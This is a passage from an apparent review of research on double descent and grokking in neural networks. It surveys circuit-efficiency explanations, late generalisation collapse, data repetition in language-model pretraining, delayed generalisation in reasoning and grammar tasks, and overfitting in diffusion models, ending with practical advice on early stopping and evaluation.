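| Ungrokking | below both capacity and critical size | memorises everything and does not generalise |
| Semi-grokking | near the critical size | memorises everything, then partly generalises |
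| Grokking | above the critical size but within capacity | memorises everything, then generalises |

Huang and colleagues use "ungrokking" for networks that never generalise, whereas Varma and colleagues use it for networks that generalise and then revert.

Double descent follows if the training set is small enough. As width grows, a network first generalises because it cannot memorise everything. At intermediate widths it can memorise everything, and memorising is still more efficient than generalising, so validation accuracy drops. At larger widths generalising becomes more efficient and accuracy recovers. With more data, generalising is already more efficient by the time a network is wide enough to memorise everything, so accuracy should not drop.

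The experiments matched this prediction. With 2,600 training pairs, validation accuracy rose as width increased, fell to zero between widths 24 and 40, and then rose again. With 3,000 pairs there was only a dip between widths 28 and 36, and with 4,000 or 5,000 pairs accuracy rose throughout. Huang and colleagues also predicted that a harder rule would widen the range of dataset sizes at which accuracy drops. When they replaced a + b with (a + b)², double descent with 3,000 pairs was much clearer, and accuracy fell to zero at width 24.

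This is the best evidence that competition between circuits can produce double descent. The peak appeared and disappeared where the theory predicted, with no wrong labels in the data. But the critical sizes were measured in networks trained for a limited time. Varma and colleagues saw networks of width 128 generalise from about 1,500 pairs after millions of epochs, so some networks that Huang and colleagues place in the ungrokking zone might have generalised later.

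A further experiment fits the theory less well. Huang and colleagues trained networks on 3,000 addition pairs together with between 3,000 and 6,000 subtraction problems with random answers. Networks now had to be about 1,570 times larger to generalise on addition. The proposed reason is that the random answers use up the network's capacity for memorising, so only a much larger network has enough weights left to learn the general rule. If so, doubling the number of random answers should have raised the required size noticeably, but it made little difference.

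### Effective parameters in both phenomena

The measure of effective parameters that Curth and colleagues proposed for simpler models gives another link. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, write each of a model's predictions as a weighted sum of the training labels. For n training examples, the effective number of parameters is

effective parameters = n × average over inputs of the sum of the squared label weights

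With 100 training examples, a model that copies the label of the nearest example puts a weight of 1 on that label and has 100 effective parameters. A model that averages all the labels gives each a weight of 0.01 and has 1 effective parameter. The number of effective parameters can differ between training inputs and new ones, because a model may copy labels in one case and average them in the other.

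Jeffares and colleagues approximated every training step by a linear one and added up the steps, because a neural network's predictions are not a weighted sum of labels. They applied this method to one-layer networks of increasing width, trained to distinguish cats from dogs. The number of effective parameters kept rising with width on training images, but on test images it fell once the networks were past the interpolation threshold. The wider networks therefore computed simpler functions away from the training data, which removes much of the conflict with the textbook U-shaped curve.

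In two grokking experiments, on polynomial regression and on MNIST with enlarged starting weights, the two numbers moved apart during training as test error improved. They separated later when generalisation came later. In both double descent and grokking, good predictions coincide with a network that is complex on its training data and simpler elsewhere. This doesn't establish a common cause, since one would expect the same of any network that memorises its training data and still predicts well on new data. The measure also gives no information about circuits or why one replaces another. It requires squared error and small learning rates, and Jeffares and colleagues had to alter the MNIST experiment to meet these conditions, which made the grokking less extreme. Neither experiment used the arithmetic tables that provide the evidence for competing circuits.

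### What the two phenomena share

In both phenomena a network that fits its training data predicts badly at first, and then predicts well after more training or with more weights, without any new data. Beyond that there are several differences:

| | Double descent | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | enlarge the peak, and seem necessary for it over training time | not needed |
| Usual measure | test error or test loss | test accuracy |
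| Usual axis | model size, training time or amount of data | training time |
| Must performance get worse first? | yes | no, it can stay flat |
| Effect of weight decay | can flatten the peak | usually shortens the delay |

Some of these differences come from what researchers habitually plot. On the division table, test loss has a clear peak while accuracy mostly stays near chance, so the same run can count as grokking or double descent depending on which is plotted. The choice of axis can also make results seem to conflict when they don't. The U-shaped curve in *Omnigrok* has no second descent, but Liu and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict double descent, because they plot test loss against the weight norm rather than the number of parameters. In Belkin and colleagues' random-feature models, the norm peaked at the interpolation threshold, so a small model and a very large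 one could have the same norm.

The difference in label noise is harder to dismiss. Davies and colleagues can describe double descent with noisy labels and grokking with clean ones by choosing different patterns, but their model has no term for label noise and doesn't predict when it will matter.

Competition between circuits is also not necessary for a peak. Linear regression below the threshold has only one best fit, so no second solution can replace it, but the error still rises to a peak. Huang and colleagues' account works where a compact rule generates all the answers. For photographs, nobody has identified a general circuit and a memorising circuit whose efficiency could be compared. *Two Speeds of Learning* avoids this difficulty by comparing the representation with the readout in both grokking and double descent, but it finds that features improve in one and worsen in the other.

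### Late collapse on unchanged data

If the generalising solution prevails because it is more efficient, it should persist as long as the data and training method stay the same. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) describes networks that lost it, which Prakash and Martin call anti-grokking. In a fuller account, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), they trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST digits, with starting weights eight times the standard size and no weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at about step 1,000,000 and had fallen to about 50% by step 10,000,000, while training accuracy remained perfect.

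The paper's abstract exaggerates when it describes a fall "back to chance", since guessing gives 10% accuracy on the digits. In a transformer learning modular addition, average test accuracy fell only from 97% to 68%. Both falls are still large. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) reports the same pattern in a GPT-2 transformer trained to combine pairs of facts from an artificial database.

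Anti-grokking differs from ungrokking because the training set never changes. It also differs from the collapse that Doshi and colleagues saw under very strong weight decay, where training accuracy fell as well. On MNIST, a weight decay of 0.01 reduced anti-grokking to a slight decline followed by a long plateau.

This is what one would expect if weight decay keeps the general solution in place, so the collapse doesn't refute circuit efficiency where decay is present. The collapse is a problem, however, for the suggestion that gradient descent alone has a similar preference. Such a preference might help a network find the general solution, but in the MNIST runs it was not enough to keep it. The optimiser could be partly responsible, because these runs used AdamW, which can keep taking sizeable steps when the gradients are tiny. Repeating the runs with plain gradient descent would show whether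 that matters.

### The spectral exponent

Prakash and Martin try to detect the collapse from the weights alone, without any test data. For each layer they square the singular values of the weight matrix, divide by one of its dimensions and look at how the results, called eigenvalues, are distributed. Among the largest ones, the density often falls roughly as a power of their size:

density at λ ∝ λ^(−α)

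The exponent α describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare. (It is unrelated to the decay strength α in the loss above.) A tenfold increase in eigenvalue size lowers the density by a factor of 10,000 if α is 4, but only 100 if α is 2. A low α therefore means a few directions dominate the layer. According to the theory behind the method, values above 5 or 6 indicate nearly random weights, 2 is ideal, and values below 2 are a sign of overfitting.

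In the MNIST network without weight decay, the exponents were:

| Layer | Before generalising (step 100,000) | At peak test accuracy (step 1,000,000) | After the collapse (step 10,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Second | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Average | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

The clear fall in the exponent separates two stages that look alike on an accuracy plot. The weight norm and three other measures did not mark the collapse clearly. But the average exponent at peak accuracy was 2.9 rather than 2, and each exponent is estimated from the tail of a set of at most 200 eigenvalues, so it depends heavily on the choice of where the tail begins.

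The exponent is also a poor warning of collapse. In the 2026 results, it dropped below 2 just after test accuracy had fallen, although the 2025 paper calls it an early indication. In modular addition, it instead rose above 2 during the collapse, reaching about 3.1 in one layer, which is a healthy value on the theory's own scale. Prakash and Martin now treat the exponent as a secondary signal and accept that a network can generalise badly even when a layer's exponent is near 2.

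Their main signal is what they call correlation traps. They shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix to destroy any arrangement, then compare its eigenvalues with those of a random matrix. For a square matrix whose entries have variance σ², nearly all eigenvalues should lie below 4σ², and a trap is an eigenvalue well above that limit. Shuffling preserves the sizes of the weights, so a trap indicates abnormal sizes rather than correlations. In a 200 by 200 layer, a single weight more than about 28 standard deviations from zero is enough to produce one.

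The MNIST networks had no traps until the collapse, when the first layer had an average of 7.5 and the second had 1. Rescaling the weights didn't produce traps in the earlier stages, so the count doesn't just reflect the overall size of the weights. But the network with weight decay also ended up with traps, two in the first layer and one in the second, although its accuracy barely fell. Prakash and Martin accept that some traps are harmless and propose identifying the harmful ones by their effect on the network's output for random inputs.

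Traps track the collapse more consistently than the exponent does, since they increased in all three kinds of network. The evidence for the collapse and for both signals comes from the same two researchers, one of whom, Martin, also wrote the software that computes the signals.

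## Whether these curves appear in large models and ordinary training

Most of the networks described so far are small, and researchers trained them for many epochs with data or starting weights that bring out the effect. Jeffares and van der Schaar call double descent and grokking edge cases, results that challenge researchers' intuitions but rarely appear in practical applications.

Their case about double descent rests on two observations. First, suitable regularisation removes the peak, and practitioners regularise almost every model they train, if only by stopping early. Second, the large studies of how loss depends on model size, for language models and image transformers, generally show no peak. On grokking, they note that attempts to find it in realistic settings had failed and that the delay becomes milder as datasets grow. Outside algorithmic data, experimenters usually produce grokking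 by greatly enlarging the initial weights, as in the MNIST runs. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) supports the point about dataset size. As the modulus of the arithmetic task grew, fewer network sizes grokked consistently, and at moduli 193, 197 and 199 no tested size showed a delay in all ten runs.

*Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) reports epoch-wise double descent in networks that sorted simulated particle collisions into four classes. It appeared with a dataset of 7 million events in classes of unequal size, but not with one of 800,000 events in equal classes. The datasets differed in both size and class balance, so either could be responsible.

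Jeffares and van der Schaar still think double descent and grokking deserve study, as test cases for general theories of deep learning. They are less interested in explanations that cover only one phenomenon. To show how easy such explanations are to find, they counted the prime numbers among a network's rounded weights and found that the count tracked test performance in an example of each phenomenon. They see more value in how double descent made researchers re-examine the bias-variance trade-off, and in how grokking led Prieto and colleagues to rounding errors in softmax. Researchers without large computing budgets can also run the experiments.

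### Why a single pass makes a difference

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so the loss on each new batch, calculated before the update, is a loss on text the network has not trained on. Training loss therefore measures almost the same thing as test loss, and a network can't fit the corpus while failing on new text from the same source. This rules out grokking in its original form for the corpus as a whole.

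A single pass also keeps the network away from the interpolation threshold. A common recipe uses 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. By Belkin and colleagues' counting method, each token supplies one target for every vocabulary entry, so the targets outnumber the parameters by far more than 20 to 1. Such a model is well to the left of the peak, and more text moves it further left.

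The missing peak in language-model scaling studies is therefore weak evidence that regularisation removed it, because those models probably would not have reached the threshold even without it. The translation models of Nakkiran and colleagues did show a peak, but they made repeated passes over far smaller datasets. Regularisation more plausibly explains a missing peak in image models, which often train for many epochs.

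### Repeated text

Single-pass training is becoming harder to sustain. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues write in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) that developers have used up the high-quality public text and that even carefully cleaned collections contain duplicates. The team trained language models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. In each run with repetition, 90% of the tokens came from documents seen once and 10% from a smaller pool that the model saw many times.

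At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model trained on 6.9 billion tokens. The repeated 10% of those tokens could be a pool of 69 million tokens seen 10 times, or 4.4 million tokens seen 155 times. Test loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, where it was 1.0% to 4.2% above the loss without repetition. Loss falls slowly with extra computation, so even these small increases matter. At its worst setting, the largest model did only as well as one trained without repetition on 67% of the computation. The 67% figure depends on a curve fitted to six runs, so it is less certain than the existence of the peak.

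A plausible reason is that a tiny pool takes little capacity to memorise, while a very large pool doesn't repeat often enough for the model to memorise it. With a pool between these sizes, the model can memorise a lot, which leaves less capacity for more general patterns. Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in linear regression with duplicated examples and some relevant features missing, so the peak doesn't depend on anything specific to transformers.

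The most harmful number of repeats fell from about 1,400 in the smallest model to about 155 in the largest. Extending the fitted trend to seven billion parameters gives about eight repeats. At around 60 billion it gives one, which means no repetition, so the trend must break down somewhere. Chudnovsky and colleagues also cite a finding by Muennighoff and colleagues that repeating a whole corpus up to about four times does almost no harm.

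This is good evidence that language-model pretraining can produce a peak in test loss. But the curve plots test loss against the number of repeats, not model size or training time, and it has no first descent.

### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a public language model with seven billion parameters. They used ten equally spaced checkpoints and four domains: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry. For each domain they took 10,000 samples from the training corpus and 10,000 from a benchmark.

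The researchers counted a training sample as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its loss was below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. They set the threshold separately for each domain so that 20% to 25% of samples qualified before the last checkpoint. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on the benchmark questions. They counted a question as generalised from the checkpoint after which the answers stayed correct, with at most one error.

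The benchmark as a whole showed no sudden improvement. Li and colleagues therefore grouped training samples by when the model memorised them, grouped benchmark questions by when the model's answers became stable, and paired sample groups with question groups that had similar text. In the four pairs they plot for mathematics, accuracy jumped some time after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for samples memorised later. They call this local grokking.

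Part of this pattern comes from the method. If a group contains only questions whose answers became stable at a given checkpoint, its accuracy is bound to jump near that checkpoint. Samples grouped by when they were memorised are also bound to have a flat loss afterwards. The accuracy jump could still have come before the loss flattened, but Li and colleagues concentrated on samples memorised early, which leaves more training time for the jump to come later.

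The same study also examined routing in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The experts that a text passes through form its pathway. After the model had memorised a group of samples, their pathways became more alike, and each pathway became more consistent from one layer to the next. Pathways for mathematics and code did not converge with each other, so this wasn't a general change in routing.

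Across checkpoints, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of −0.93 to −0.98 with the distance between pathways, depending on the domain, and of 0.92 to 0.99 with consistency. Its correlation with validation loss ranged from −0.58 to 0.55. But Li and colleagues included only checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, and the published rank correlations are consistent with four to six checkpoints per domain. With so few points, any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly. The measures might be a way to monitor training with little compute, but they have not yet forecast accuracy in a new training run.

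The study shows that benchmark performance can keep improving while the loss on some training text is flat, but this is not grokking in the original sense. In Power and colleagues' experiments, the network had fitted a fixed set of equations perfectly but was still failing on others from the same table. OLMoE saw most of its text about once, so a low loss on a passage may only mean that the passage was easy to predict. The benchmarks also test a different task from the one the model trained on.

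*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) makes a closer comparison by testing the same grammatical rule on familiar and unfamiliar phrases. Muckatira and colleagues trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens of web text. Each test pair places phrases such as "this sketch" and "this sketches" in otherwise identical sentences, and the model should give the correct sentence the higher probability. A pair counted as exposed if either phrase occurred word for word in the training text.

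For five grammatical rules, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before they did on unexposed pairs. A sixth rule showed no delay. Random splits of the same sizes did not reproduce the delays, but exposure may not be their only cause. Phrases that occur in web text probably contain more common words, which could make them easier whether or not the model has seen the exact phrase. A pair also counted as exposed even if its phrase appeared only late in the run, after accuracy had already risen.

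### Reasoning in two steps

Longer delays appear when researchers train transformers on artificial collections of facts. If Ana's teacher is Boris and Boris was born in Oslo, a network can work out where Ana's teacher was born by combining the two facts. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 such single facts and on some of the facts that follow from combining two of them. It fitted the training data within about 14,000 training steps, when its accuracy on new questions that required combining two facts was at most 9.2%. Accuracy on these questions became nearly perfect only after about 50 times as many training steps.

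How quickly the network generalised depended on the ratio of two-step facts to single facts, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. At a ratio of 18, accuracy on new questions reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data.

Circuit efficiency can explain both this result and the critical dataset size that Varma and colleagues proposed, although the two seem to conflict. The two-step training questions used 38,000 of the single facts, with 7.2 two-step facts for each. A network that memorises everything must therefore store about 312,000 items in total, while a network that looks up the two facts in turn needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 76,000. Doubling the number of people and places doubles both figures, so neither solution gains an advantage. In an arithmetic table, by contrast, every extra cell adds to what a network must store to memorise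 the table, but not to what it must store to apply the rule.

The transformer never learned to combine the 2,000 facts that it had seen only on their own, even after two million steps. Wang and colleagues traced this failure to where the network stores facts. The earlier layers look up the first fact and the later layers look up the second, and training does not cause the later layers to store a fact that never comes second. When the task was to compare two people's ages or other attributes, the network looked up both facts in the same layers, and it also succeeded with facts it had seen only on their own.

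He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, asked whether the long wait is necessary. They used a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, so a stored fact is available for both steps of a question. It fitted its training data after about 100,000 training steps but took a million to combine facts it had seen only individually. When they added training questions that used each of those facts in both positions, the network answered new combinations within 300,000 training steps. In both cases, its intermediate activity represented the person or place linking the two facts, Boris in the example.

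In a third run, they added questions that used those facts only in the second position. The accuracy curve looked like grokking, but the network reached its answers without that intermediate step. When it later learned new facts, it could not combine them with old ones. A late jump in accuracy therefore does not prove that a network has learned the intended rule. He and colleagues conclude that long training can compensate for missing examples, but is unnecessary when there are enough suitable examples.

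In *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) also found that their transformers generalised in stages. The models first memorised, then generalised to new questions of a familiar kind, and only later to questions from a different distribution.

### Grammar that validation data do not test

A network can have high validation accuracy while relying on the wrong rule. To turn "The dog that has barked can sleep" into a question, English moves "can", the auxiliary of the main clause. If the main clause's auxiliary comes first in every training sentence, a network could instead learn to move the first auxiliary, which in this example is "has".

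Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained transformers on ambiguous data of this kind and tested them on sentences for which the two rules give different answers. Average accuracy on these sentences was below 40% if training stopped when validation accuracy levelled off, but rose to nearly 90% when training continued to 300,000 steps. On a similar task with verb tenses, it rose from below 50% to nearly 80%. Networks of intermediate depth succeeded most often, while very shallow and very deep ones usually failed.

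Unlike in the original grokking experiments, validation accuracy was already near its maximum, and the delay affected only sentences with a new structure. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that this kind of late improvement occurs beyond the narrow setting where grokking was first observed. It may matter more in practice, because the validation score can be good before the network has learned the rule.

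### Double descent in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, show a peak, but the second descent after it brings little benefit. During training, the network learns to predict the noise added to each image, which is a regression problem. Large diffusion models tend to reproduce their training images, although one might expect very large networks to overfit harmlessly on such a problem.

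In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) investigated why. They trained U-Nets, a standard type of image network, on 32-by-32-pixel greyscale photographs of faces. The networks had between about 29,000 and 240 million parameters and trained for two million steps. Each photograph had a fixed number of noisy versions.

With n photographs of d pixels and m noisy versions of each, the network has n × m × d numbers to fit. For 2,048 photographs and eight noisy versions of each, that is 16.8 million, and test loss peaked at roughly this number of parameters. Beyond the peak, the loss fell again but levelled off above its first minimum. Urfin and colleagues also solved a random-feature model exactly. In that model, the loss starts to rise at about n × d parameters regardless of m, which would be 2.1 million here.

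The second descent stops short because larger networks come closer to a solution that is best for the training photographs but not for new ones. For a finite training set, the best way to remove noise is to move every noisy input back towards one of the training photographs. Loss therefore falls on fresh noise added to those photographs but stays high on new photographs. In the random-feature model, variance shrinks past the peak, as in ordinary regression, but bias keeps growing. Overfitting in that model is harmless with one noisy version per image but already visibly harmful with two.

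Real training adds fresh noise at every epoch, so m is roughly the number of epochs, which is about 2,000 for two well-known models. By this count, a model trained this way on CIFAR-10's 50,000 colour photographs would reach the peak at about 300 billion parameters. Urfin and colleagues don't expect the count to hold for every architecture, and they tested it on only one collection of photographs. Still, it suggests practitioners will encounter the rising part of the curve but not the peak. That supports Jeffares and van der Schaar's view of the peak, but the overfitting before it is a practical problem.

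When Urfin and colleagues regularised each U-Net by stopping training at its lowest test loss, the peak disappeared and the loss fell steadily with network size. A large network stopped early did better than any small one trained to the end. However, the early-stopped networks still showed double descent on a standard score that compares generated images with real ones. Urfin and colleagues conjecture that stopping at the best value of that score would remove this double descent too.

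### Small fine-tuning sets and rare skills

Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, brings back the conditions that a single pass removes. The dataset may have only a few thousand examples, which the model can easily memorise, and training often repeats them. He and colleagues saw a delay return when they fine-tuned their transformers on 2,000 new facts. The networks could soon use a new fact as the first of two steps, but they needed either another long period of training or many more examples to use it as the second.

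It is still a conjecture that fine-tuning large language models produces delayed generalization. The embedding-rotation results of Jeong and colleagues suggest that the delay should be short if pretraining has already produced the right features, and long if the new task needs different ones. A large model fine-tuned on a small dataset is probably well past the interpolation threshold, so a peak in test error as model size increases seems less likely than a delay.

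Rare skills are a similar case, because a corpus of a trillion tokens may contain only a few hundred examples of some rule, few enough for the model to memorise without a visible change in the average loss. The results on grammar and on OLMoE are compatible with this, but neither study measured memorisation of a rare rule directly. The two-step experiments also suggest that the number of examples matters less than how often the examples combine each fact with others.

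### Consequences for early stopping, regularisation and monitoring

Choosing among checkpoints from the whole run avoids stopping too soon, but it depends on good validation data. In the grammar experiments, selecting on ordinary validation sentences would have favoured a network that had learned the wrong rule, so the data should include cases where the intended rule and likely shortcuts give different answers.

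A flat curve alone does not justify training 50 times longer. Many networks in these experiments never generalised, and a better weight decay setting or more varied examples often led to generalisation sooner. For two-step reasoning, adding examples that use each fact in both positions takes less compute than training longer, if such examples are available.

The advice on regularisation from linear regression also applies to diffusion models. A large model with a well-tuned penalty or stopping point is a better choice than a small model selected to avoid the peak. The stopping point needs particular care in diffusion models because longer training leads them to copy their training images. Urfin and colleagues cite evidence that the time before copying begins grows in proportion to the number of training images, while the time needed to generate good images does not. A stopping point chosen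 for a large dataset may therefore be far too late for a small one.

Average training loss does not reliably reveal any of these problems. Separate tests for each important skill can reveal improvements that don't show in the average. Developers of language models should also count how often each document recurs, because the damage did not depend only on the share of repeated text. For image generators, a direct check is to compare generated images with their nearest training images.
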